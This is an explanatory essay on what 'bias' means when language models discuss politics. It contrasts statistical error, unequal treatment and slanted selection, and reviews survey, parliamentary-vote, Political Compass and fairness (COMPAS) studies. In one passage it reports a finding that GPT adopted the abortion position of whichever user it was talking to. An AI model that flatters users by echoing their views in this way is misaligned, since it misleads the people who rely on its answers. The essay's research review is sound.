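# What "Bias" Means When a Language Model Talks About Politics: Statistical Error, Unfair Treatment and Slanted Selection

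## Three meanings of one word

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are language models set up for conversation. Hundreds of millions of people get answers to political questions from them, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). Many researchers have tested whether those answers favour one side, and most report a tilt to the left, according to the survey in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). These findings are harder to interpret, because "bias" has at least three meanings. Statisticians use it for systematic error, researchers on machine-learning fairness for unequal treatment, and critics of journalism for slanted selection.

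### One question, three checks

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the death penalty should be abolished, and every statement in the reply is true. The reply covers the risk of executing an innocent person, the cost of long appeals and the uneven use of the penalty across racial groups. It gives one sentence to the view that some murderers deserve to die, and it ends with the remark that people's values differ.

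Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a statistician would ask the question a few hundred times, score each reply on a scale from "keep" to "abolish", and compare the average with a reference, which is the value the replies ought to have. If the chatbot is supposed to mirror the public, the reference might be the share of the country's adults who favour abolition. Replies that scatter evenly around the reference are merely noisy. Statistical bias is a systematic gap between the average reply and the reference.

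A fairness researcher would change the request, using paired prompts. One asks for a speech in favour of abolition and the other for a speech in favour of keeping the penalty. The researcher then checks whether the chatbot writes both with the same care or hedges and refuses more on one side. The researcher could also keep the question the same and vary what the user has revealed about their own politics. Here, "unbiased" means equal treatment, so the system does not favour one group or viewpoint over another without a relevant reason.

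A newspaper's ombudsman, who handles readers' complaints about coverage, can judge a single reply. The ombudsman looks for slant, a choice of facts, arguments, sources or words that favours one side even if every statement is true, and would notice three developed arguments set against one sentence. Researchers have begun to write such checks into instructions for AI judges. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test on international conflicts, has its judge look for "collateral damage" in one place and "civilian casualties" in another, or for five detailed legal arguments set against two brief points. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) flags an answer that leaves out one side's facts or treats one position as the only defensible one. Counting arguments is not enough, though. Under the definition of neutrality in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which follows Wikipedia's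 policy, a neutral text presents significant viewpoints in fair proportion and does not exaggerate fringe views. So the ombudsman, too, needs some idea of how much room each side of the death-penalty debate deserves.

### How a chatbot comes by its answers

A chatbot can favour a side without anyone having planned it. In Timoneda's account, the model first learns from a huge collection of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. If given "What is the capital of France?" at this stage, it is likely to continue with another question, such as "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers then train it on requests paired with good responses, and a few thousand pairs are enough to teach it to answer questions. Next, people rank four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The developer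 trains a second model to predict these rankings and adjusts the language model until its answers score well. The raters apply written rules along with their own judgment. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec", and Anthropic calls its version a "constitution". Finally, the developer can add filters that block a request or alter a reply, and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that accompanies every conversation.

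A political lean might enter at any of these steps. The training text may contain more writing from one side. Raters tend to prefer answers they agree with. Whoever writes the rules must decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. For the death penalty, that decision strongly affects the reply. Developers disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

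In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training datasets of three open models and sorted them by political leaning. Only about 5 percent of the documents used for initial training leaned left or right, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the much smaller datasets used for later training, which were available for only one of the models, there were 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The models' positions on eight policy issues also correlated strongly with the positions in their training data, at 0.88 on average. Eight issues is a small sample, however, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not establish that changing the data would change the model.

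The later stages of training also matter. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models, which have had only the initial training, already gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations for the United States, though milder ones than finished chatbots gave. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared attitudes towards countries in base and finished models from seven developers. In six cases, later training had moved the answers in favour of the developer's own country or region, often from a much more neutral start. Most likely, the training text sets a left-right direction that later training strengthens, while preferences between countries come mainly from the later training. But few developers release the data needed to check this.

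### Bias as a broken symmetry

In the 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that the statistician's, the fairness researcher's and the ombudsman's uses of the word are connected. Kelly starts from the idea that bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. An occasional error is not enough. A review in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a criminal court, which ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court that sometimes fails because the evidence was faulty has made mistakes, but one that fails because the judge presumes that defendants of one race are guilty is biased.

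This first formula has two kinds of counterexample. People call a weighted coin biased without criticising the coin. People also depart from norms systematically without being biased, and Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, mentions someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". Kelly responds by bringing in symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike in whatever respect matters in the context. A weighted coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, while a mispronunciation breaks no obvious symmetry.

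Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, apply this to AI and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They prefer this to the looser "deviation from a standard", under which every crime would count as a bias. The death-penalty example fits their definition fairly well. The statistician wants errors towards abolition and errors towards retention to cancel out. The fairness researcher expects a speech to be equally good whichever side the user requests. The ombudsman wants arguments from both camps to be included or dropped by the same test.

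The three meanings share a form but can give different answers about the same case. The review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a basketball referee who penalises the attacking player every time a defender has committed the foul, and does so equally often for both teams. The reviewer considers this referee incompetent, not biased, and takes the case as a counterexample to Kelly's original formula. The referee treats the two teams symmetrically, but a statistician would still find bias in the calls because the errors all go against the attacking player. Both descriptions are correct because they concern different symmetries.

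An asymmetry is not a fault in itself, but Waters and Honenberger give three reasons why one can be objectionable. The first is erroneous representation, where the asymmetry makes the system less accurate about something it is supposed to describe, as when Caucasian faces make up more than half of the images used to train a face-recognition program. The second is unfair treatment, where the asymmetry leads to an unfair division of resources between people or groups, and they count attention as a resource. The third is violation of process ideals, where the system departs from a valid standard for how it should do its task, such as a rule of logic or probability theory. Their example is a language model that favours the most frequent answer in its training data over rarer but more accurate ones.

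Statistical bias belongs under erroneous representation, and the fairness sense under unfair treatment. Slant is harder to place. A selection of true facts can give a misleading picture, which is an error of representation, but it can also deny one side its share of attention or break an editor's rules for handling evidence. Breaking those rules would violate a process ideal, since Waters and Honenberger's process ideals include impartiality in labelling data and procedures that an organisation has adopted for itself. They accept that one asymmetry can be wrong in several ways. In one of their cases, a food charity promises to rank applications by need but puts every application from certain places at the bottom of the list. The charity has broken its own procedure and arguably also treated people unfairly.

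The statement "this chatbot is biased" is therefore incomplete. Waters and Honenberger recommend that anyone who makes such a claim specify which symmetry the system violates, whether the violation is undesirable in that context, and why. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, show why this is needed with the example of a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who uses it secretly is cheating the other players, but students whose teacher has invited them to roll as many sixes as they can, by any creative means, may use an identical die without wronging anyone.

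Some biases need no remedy. A hospital dataset that shows more prostate cancer among men than among women reflects a real difference in who gets the disease. Autocorrect is useful only because it favours "the" over "teh". Johnson defends a rival account in which evidence always fits more than one conclusion, and biases are the assumptions that let a mind or a program settle on one, such as the assumption in human vision that light comes from above. A learning system with no biases in this sense could not generalise from its data. The US standards institute NIST also holds that zero risk of bias in an AI system is unattainable.

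A developer could abuse this point, and Waters and Honenberger warn against arguing that bias is fine because it is inevitable. A model trained mainly on English-language sources may absorb individualist and pro-Western assumptions. Waters and Honenberger call this "worldview bias" and describe it as probably unavoidable but consequential. They recommend that developers document it and that people keep it in mind when they interpret the model's output.

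Naming the standard will not end political quarrels over chatbots. On Kelly's account, they will persist because people judge others by the norms they themselves think are correct. A reader who finds the case against the death penalty overwhelming may think the reply described above is proportionate, while a supporter of the penalty will probably think it is slanted. They disagree about how much room the case for the penalty deserves, and they can't settle that by reading the reply more closely.

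### Lean and bias

Philosophers still disagree about whether a harmless tendency can be called a bias. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against a non-pejorative sense of the word, while Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use is a misuse. The dispute matters less for political text if a separate word, "lean", is used for the neutral description. A model's lean is the average political direction of its answers on a stated scale, whether or not that direction is wrong.

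Ceron and colleagues measure something close to a lean, but they write of "stances" because readers often take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting. They took 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries and put each one to a model in 72 versions, with different wordings and instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 per statement. Each policy issue gets a score between −1 and 1. A score near either end means that the model's answers almost always take the same side, and a score near zero means that they are split.

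A model that scored 0.4 towards abolition of the death penalty on such a scale would have a lean. To call that lean a statistical bias, a critic must also say what the score should have been, and zero is only one possible answer. To call it unequal treatment or slant, the critic needs different evidence, from paired prompts or from the text of the replies. Much of the literature calls a lean a bias without supplying either the correct score or this evidence. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* concedes that many of the studies use poor methods, but argues that so many similar results must still show that the bias exists. Agreement between studies is weaker evidence when they share the same flaws, and these studies mostly agree only that models lean.

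Not every paper uses "lean" descriptively. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, assigns a political lean only to answers that fail its check for approximate neutrality, so "lean" there implies a fault. In the descriptive sense, a lean is an average, so it can hide differences in how a model answers different users. Timoneda found that on abortion, OpenAI's GPT adopted the position of whichever user it was talking to. If a system like that were tested on equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, its lean could be close to zero even though it told nearly everyone that they were right.

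## Bias as systematic error: comparing a model with a reference

Statisticians define bias for an estimator, which is a rule that turns data into an estimate of an unknown quantity. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults whether they favour a policy and reports the share who do. The rule is "report the share in the sample", and the unknown quantity is the share among all adults. The bias of the rule is

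bias = E[θ̂] − θ

Here θ is the true value, θ̂ is the estimate, and E[θ̂] is its expected value, the average the rule would give if the pollster repeated the whole poll endlessly.

### Bias, variance and sampling

Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. If 60% of adults favour the policy, a pollster who gets 50, 60 and 70% in three polls has a lot of variance and no visible bias. One who gets 69, 70 and 71% has little variance and a bias of about 10 points. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so statisticians sometimes accept a slightly biased rule whose estimates scatter much less. Averaging many polls reduces the scatter but does not change the bias.

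A common cause is sampling bias, which arises when some members of a population are more likely than others to be sampled. Polls that reach too few young people will tend to err in the same direction, and making them bigger only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Pollsters try to correct this with weights, so that each young respondent counts for more. Language models have a similar problem, because neither the people who wrote the training text nor the raters are a random sample of the public.

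The main advantage of the statistical definition is that people who disagree about politics can all use it. Once they have agreed on a reference, a socialist and a libertarian who run the same test will get the same number, apart from chance. Neither has to decide which groups deserve equal treatment or how much space an argument deserves. The result also has a size and a direction, which a fairness researcher or an ombudsman can seldom provide. A developer can therefore check whether a change to the model reduced the bias.

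But the formula requires a reference value, θ, and the result depends on which one the tester chooses. Suppose 60% of a country's adults favour a policy, and a chatbot favours it in 90 of 100 independent runs. Compared with that public, the chatbot has a bias of 30 percentage points. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large, since the typical random error with 100 runs is only about 3 points. A tester who thinks a neutral chatbot should split evenly would report a bias of 40 points, while one who compares it with a region where 90% favour the policy would report zero. Increasing the number of runs to 10,000 would reduce the random error to about 0.3 points, but it would not resolve the disagreement between the three testers.

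Sometimes a user's question determines the true value. If 60% of adults favour a policy and a user asks what share do, a chatbot that keeps replying "90%" is wrong. The question "Is this a good policy?" doesn't determine a number to compare answers with, so researchers have tried using public opinion, votes in parliament and the centre of a political questionnaire as references.

### Public opinion

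Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, along with the respondents' answers and Pew's weights against sampling bias. For each question they read off the probability that a model gave to each answer. They then calculated how much of this probability they would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's distribution into the public's. Averaged over all questions, the score is

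alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is that distance and N is the number of answers. A perfect match scores 1. In the example above there are two answers, W is 0.3, and the chatbot scores 0.7. A chatbot that favoured the policy in only 30 runs would also score 0.7, because the formula keeps the size of the gap and drops its direction. Strictly speaking, then, it measures error and not bias. To find a direction, Santurkar and colleagues looked at which groups each model resembled most.

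Even the least typical of 60 demographic groups was closer to the whole public than any of the models was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback most resembled liberal, educated and well-off respondents. The newest of these models, text-davinci-003, had a similarity score of 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative respondents, so it was not especially close to either group.

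One reason for the low scores is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its answers approved of Joe Biden almost every time, while real Democrats were divided. A model that always gives the majority's answer will score badly on this test. In the 60% example, it would match the majority position but be 40 points off the public's split. A user who asks once sees only one answer, so it's not obvious that a chatbot's repeated answers should be as divided as a population's.

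Santurkar and colleagues also found that all the models matched people aged 65 and over poorly, and noted that hardly any of the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper were that old. Sampling bias among the raters may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it, because base models, which are trained without raters, also matched this group poorly.

These models are long out of date, and much of the later work asks models to imitate particular respondents, which supplies a true value to compare their answers with. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, had GPT-4o mini predict how Americans of a given ideology, race and gender had answered 84 policy questions in a large 2022 survey. In one version the model played a single respondent 20 times, and in the other it estimated the percentages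 directly. The direct estimates were closer to the survey in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons. The role-played answers had far too little spread, whereas the direct estimates had slightly too much. A model can therefore be better at estimating public opinion than at playing individual respondents, although Gong and colleagues could not rule out that summaries of the survey were in the model's training data.

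More detailed profiles have not solved the problem. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave open models the profiles of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults, and had them choose between the same pairs of policy proposals those people had judged. In the main Chilean test, the models agreed with the matching person in 51 to 57% of choices, where chance would give 50%. On a held-out set of Chilean choices, the models were right 53 to 61% of the time, while always picking the more popular proposal was right 68% of the time. When they mapped the participants by their choices, the simulated people showed at most about a tenth of the variance of the real ones.

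Yet swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12 and 31% of the same models' choices. In Chile, one model's left-right divisions across issues at first correlated negatively with those of real Chileans, at about −0.44. The correlation rose to 0.41 after the researchers labelled the ends of the left-right scale "extreme left" and "extreme right". The model had apparently misinterpreted the scale's numbers. A tester who had used only the unlabelled scale could have mistaken that error for a political finding.

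Polls used as a reference have errors of their own. Gong and colleagues point out that fewer people now answer polls and that pollsters have trouble reaching some groups, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that Pew's respondents may give answers they think sound acceptable. Public opinion also changes, so a model that matched it when it was trained can become biased later even if the model stays the same. A tester also has to choose which public to compare the model with, since a chatbot used in Chile and France can't match both on questions where the two countries disagree.

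### Parliamentary votes

Parliamentary votes avoid some of these difficulties because they are public decisions on real proposals. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions and had language models vote on each. They showed the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, since preambles often contain persuasive language. They then counted how often each model voted with each party.

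In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing and far-right parties, such as the PVV in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain. Rewording the instructions in the Dutch and Norwegian tests changed some votes, mostly those of the smaller models, but the pattern held. These results are good evidence of a lean, at least for the models in the study. All of them were small or old by the standards of late 2026, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini among the strongest.

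Chen and colleagues also placed models and parties on the same economic and cultural scales. Political scientists had already rated most of the parties from left to right on economics, and from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist on culture. The researchers derived a formula that predicted these ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The models came out centre-left on economics. On the cultural scale, though, they scored about 5 to 6 in the Dutch results, near the Christian democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. The paper's summary that models hold "liberal-progressive" cultural values fits Norway better than the Netherlands.

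Voting records have a clear advantage over a questionnaire, since nobody picks a few dozen statements by hand, but they don't yield a single true value. The Dutch data contain 15 parties that disagree with one another, so every model will be far from some of them. To turn agreement rates into a bias, a critic must first say whether an unbiased model would stand with the median party, the average weighted by seats, or whatever majority passed the motion. Parties also vote tactically, so a coalition partner may oppose a motion it likes. Agreement rates can also reflect a habit of answering "for", because a model with that habit will tend to agree with whichever parties support the most motions, regardless of their content.

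### The centre of a questionnaire

The most popular reference is the midpoint of the Political Compass Test, a website quiz with 62 statements. Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", and the site places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Both axes run from −10 to 10. Studies regularly report that chatbots land in the left-libertarian quarter. If the midpoint is the reference, their distance from (0, 0) would be the size of their bias.

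Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, give good reasons not to treat the quiz's (0, 0) point as the political centre. The quiz dates from 2001, and they know of no substantial revision since. Nothing suggests that (0, 0) is where the average person in any country stands today. They also reconstructed the hidden scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the site. Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis, and one, about restrictions on monopolies, towards neither. Random guessing gives an expected score of (0, 0), so a model that ignores the statements and answers at random will also land at the apparent centre on average. Always picking the first option, "strongly disagree", gives (0, 4.36), which looks clearly authoritarian but doesn't reflect any political view.

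Debevc and colleagues then tested how much a model's position depends on how the questions are asked. They used eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, in 14 languages. Testing every combination would have been an enormous task, so they drew 300 configurations that varied the language, instructions, introductory text, option order and answer symbols. For each configuration they read the probabilities of the four answers directly, which removes the randomness of sampling. They also reversed the options and answer symbols in a balanced way, so a preference for the first option or the letter A would cancel out.

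The larger models mostly leaned left-libertarian. In the largest Gemma model, about 70% of the most likely answers pointed in that direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. The smallest Gemma model scored 50% on both axes, and the test detected no consistent response to the politics of the statements. It still looked like the most moderate of the eight because it sat near the centre of the map. When the researchers told the largest model to be a centrist, it gave far fewer "strongly" answers but did not become much more balanced, with 64% of its economic answers and 71% of its social ones still pointing left-libertarian.

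Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the wording of the instructions mattered too. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) had also reported strong effects of wording. A score from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a model's lean, because it samples only one of the possible ways to ask. Averaging over 300 configurations gives a much steadier figure, but it still depends on which configurations the tester included. In English-only tests where the Qwen models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, their reasoning mode put them another 0.33 points to the left on economics. There is no complete list of prompts from which to draw a fair sample. A log of real conversations would come closest, but it would contain few requests like the test's, which asks the model to rate 62 propositions.

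A claim that larger models tend to land on the left-libertarian side is fairly safe. A claim that one model is half a point to the left of another means little unless both were tested with the same form of the test, and even then another form might reverse the order. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) shows this for five models in English, Spanish and French. All five stayed on the economic left in every language. But GPT-3.5 moved from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French, while the much newer GPT-5.2 moved the other way, from −5.7 to −7.4. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and another language, depending on the language and the axis.

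Some of those reversals involved models that were almost tied, but the large shifts were not random noise. Those that did not depend on a few particular statements were more than twice as large as their variation between runs, and most remained when the researchers replaced the official translations with new ones. Other questionnaires may give steadier results. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study that used statements from voting-advice websites and found very few differences between five European languages.

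A test with low variance may still not measure what its label says. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three questionnaires to 26 models, ten times each. Differences between models accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in scores, so repeating a test gave much the same result. Yet the social axis of the Political Compass had almost no correlation (0.05) with the authority axis of another quiz, SapplyValues. It correlated more strongly (−0.64) with that quiz's scale of cultural progressivism. A model that scores as libertarian on the Compass may therefore just be culturally progressive, with no particular view about state power.

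*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Compass by arguing that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. This is often true, but Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports an exception. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved clearly to the right on the Compass since an earlier test, while a Pew quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Both results can be accurate summaries of Grok's answers, because the two quizzes cover different topics and have different midpoints.

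### Is a descriptive reference neutral?

Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024), in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, argue that a tester cannot stay out of politics by using surveys and voting records as the reference, even though these describe something real. They borrow a scheme from the philosophers Deery and Bailey, who sort language technology by whether it describes the world accurately and whether it is as it morally ought to be. In Utopia Land, the technology meets both conditions because the world itself is just. In Disaster Land, it meets neither, and nobody would want to build it. The real choice is between Fantasy Land, where the model meets a moral ideal but misdescribes the world, and Dilemma Land, where it accurately describes an unjust world.

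Their examples come mostly from gender and work. One study compared a model with Norwegian employment statistics and found that it tended to treat gender-balanced occupations as male-dominated. By that test, an unbiased model would reproduce the Norwegian labour market, including any imbalance that results from discrimination. Yun and colleagues call choosing such a target "a strong normative position" because it assumes that the status quo is worth reproducing. Choosing which statistics to use, or whose judgments to treat as the human baseline, is also a political decision. The same argument applies to opinion polls. If 60% of a public holds a prejudice, a model with zero bias relative to that public will express the prejudice in 60% of its answers.

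A statistician can reply that measuring a gap doesn't commit anyone to closing it. The claim that a chatbot favours a policy 30 percentage points more often than the country's adults do is true or false whether or not one agrees with those adults. A tester can also report how far the chatbot is from an even split and from opinion in a neighbouring region, and let readers decide which gap matters. Santurkar and colleagues take a similar view when they call their survey comparison a probe and warn developers against optimising for it.

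The reply works as long as the claim names its reference. People usually leave the reference out when they say that a model "is biased" and should be fixed, and even careful researchers can move from measuring a difference to recommending a change. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), an article about the survey study, Santurkar says that the team is not judging whether the models' leanings are good or bad. But earlier in the article, Santurkar says that models and public opinion "should be more closely aligned." That recommendation may well be right, but a survey of people's opinions can't show that a chatbot should express the same ones.

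## Bias as unequal treatment: machine-learning fairness applied to political views

Fairness researchers can call a chatbot biased without first deciding which opinions it ought to express, because they compare how it treats each side. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) offers an influential definition, under which a system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people or groups. Discrimination is unfair if it denies someone a good, or imposes a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. In one of their examples, a program that advises a lender can reasonably turn down people who rarely pay their bills, but it is biased if it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames.

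The definition doesn't list the appropriate grounds, and people disagree about which grounds are appropriate in politics. For example, they may disagree about whether a filter for false posts should be allowed to flag one party's supporters more often if those supporters post more falsehoods. Computer scientists have tried to define "equal treatment" precisely enough to answer such questions, but they have produced several criteria that conflict with each other.

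### The fairness criteria

Suppose a platform runs a filter that flags posts as false, and its users belong to two groups. Four criteria are common:

- Demographic parity holds if the filter flags the same share of each group's posts. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this statistical parity. It suits hiring or admissions, where a law may require equal proportions, but Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.
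- Equal error rates hold if the filter wrongly flags the same share of each group's true posts and misses the same share of each group's false ones.
- Calibration holds if a score means the same thing in each group. Of the posts that the filter rates as 70% likely to be false, 70% should turn out to be false, whoever wrote them. For a filter that only answers yes or no, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires the same share of flags to be correct in each group.
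- Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017, holds if the decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group. For a post, the simplest version is to keep the words and change the author's party.

Testing for counterfactual fairness requires an experiment, or a theory of what group membership changes about a person, because a table of results alone can't establish it.

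### The COMPAS dispute

These criteria conflicted publicly in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the program's ratings of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. COMPAS was clearly biased by the standard of equal error rates. Among people with no new arrest, ProPublica found that it had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones as higher risk. Among people who reoffended, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones as low risk.

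Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's own figures roughly support this. Among defendants with a higher-risk rating, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could draw nearly the same conclusion from that rating for either group.

Chouldechova showed why both sides could be right. Let p be the base rate, which is how common a property is within a group before any system judges it. Let PPV be the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, FPR the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating, and FNR the share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating. These quantities always satisfy

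FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, they can't also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any program with the same positive predictive value for both groups would have had unequal error rates.

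Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who have the property being predicted, and the same average score across groups for people who lack it. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores assigned by people.

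*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a data-processing mistake by ProPublica that had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changed the error rates, so the main finding held.

### A filter for false posts

The same arithmetic applies to political content. Suppose supporters of party A and party B each write 1,000 posts, but party B's supporters write twice as many false ones. A filter flags 80% of the false posts and 10% of the true ones, whichever party the author supports.

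| | Party A's supporters | Party B's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 100 | 200 |
| True posts | 900 | 800 |
| False posts flagged | 80 | 160 |
| True posts flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 17% | 24% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 67% |

Party B's supporters can complain that the filter flags 24% of their posts but only 17% of their opponents'. Party A's supporters can complain that most of the flags on their posts are mistakes. The platform can reply that a true post has the same 10% chance of being flagged whichever side wrote it.

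All of this is accurate, but fixing one complaint creates another. To make 67% of party A's flags correct while still catching 80 of its false posts, the filter would have to cut party A's wrongly flagged posts from 90 to 40. True posts by party B supporters would then be more than twice as likely to be flagged as true posts by party A supporters (10% versus 4.4%). To flag only 17% of party B's posts, the platform could drop 70 of party B's 240 flags at random, but it would then catch about 57% of party B's false posts instead of 80%.

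If the filter's only job is to find false posts, unequal error rates would be the best evidence of bias, because they would mean that equally true posts are treated differently depending on the author's party. This filter's error rates are equal. The difference in flag rates (17% and 24%) is weak evidence of bias, since even a perfect filter would flag 10% of one party's posts and 20% of the other's. The difference in the share of flags that are correct matters mostly to readers, who would have good reason to trust a warning less on a party A post.

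That verdict assumes that someone has correctly identified the false posts. Suppose the fact-checkers lean against party B, and 100 of the 200 party B posts they marked as false are true. The two base rates are then equal. The filter copies the fact-checkers' pattern, so it flags 80 of those 100 posts along with 80 of party B's other 800 true posts. It wrongly flags 160 of 900 true posts, or 18%, compared with 10% for party A. Yet anyone who tests it against the fact-checkers' labels will find equal error rates.

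The labels a language model assigns can also depend on politics. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing or right-wing personas and had them look for hate speech. With a left-wing persona, Llama-3.1-70B classed 65% of the content aimed at Democrats and 56% of the content aimed at Republicans as hateful. With a right-wing persona, the figures were 49% and 68%. Without personas, the differences can be much smaller. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measured how a short topic prefix changed a model's rate of false alarms. For GPT-3.5, a Republican prefix added 1.2 percentage points and a Democratic prefix added 0.4. For GPT-4, the effects were 0.2 and zero, though both models are now very old.

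### Suspensions on Twitter

American conservatives have often taken unequal enforcement on social media as proof of bias. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* that tested this inference. The researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag about the 2020 US election and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

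The two groups had also behaved differently before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, and by their ratings the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Because fact-checkers may lean left, the researchers also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people with equal numbers from each side, and the result was about the same. Adding these ratings deals with the mislabelling problem better than using professional ratings alone. The team found similar associations in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

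The study weakens the argument that unequal suspension rates show a biased policy but, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not rule out bias at Twitter. A direct test of equal treatment would compare suspension rates among conservatives and liberals who had broken the same rules equally often. The sample was also limited to politically active users in one period, and the quality of a website is only a rough guide to whether a particular link is false.

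Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes, the system in which users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to one another's posts. A note appears publicly only if users who usually disagree rate it helpful. Of 19,569 notes that passed this test between January 2023 and June 2024, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Republicans did not post more than Democrats in a random sample of posts, so volume doesn't explain the gap.

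On X in that period, 10.4% of the notes on Republican posts succeeded, compared with 6.8% of those on Democratic posts. If the only explanation were that partisan note-writers targeted Republicans, the notes on Republican posts should have failed more often when people from the other side voted on them. The success rates are therefore strong evidence that the base rates differed, although they cover only posts that somebody chose to annotate.

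People on X also ask chatbots to check posts. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand analysed nearly 1.7 million such requests to Grok and Perplexity. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, but when both checked the same post, they agreed only 52.6% of the time. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's replies on X matched human fact-checkers in 54.5% of cases, while the fact-checkers matched one another in 64%. Given this much disagreement, neither chatbot's verdicts would be a reliable standard for measuring another system's error rates.

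### From people to viewpoints: paired prompts

COMPAS and the filter classify cases that have a right answer, but many political requests to a chatbot have none. When two users ask for opposing speeches on the death penalty, there is no correct answer against which to measure error rates or calibration. Researchers can still use paired prompts to answer the counterfactual question of whether the chatbot would have done the job as well for the other side. The groups being compared are then viewpoints, and the outcome is the quality of a text, which somebody has to judge.

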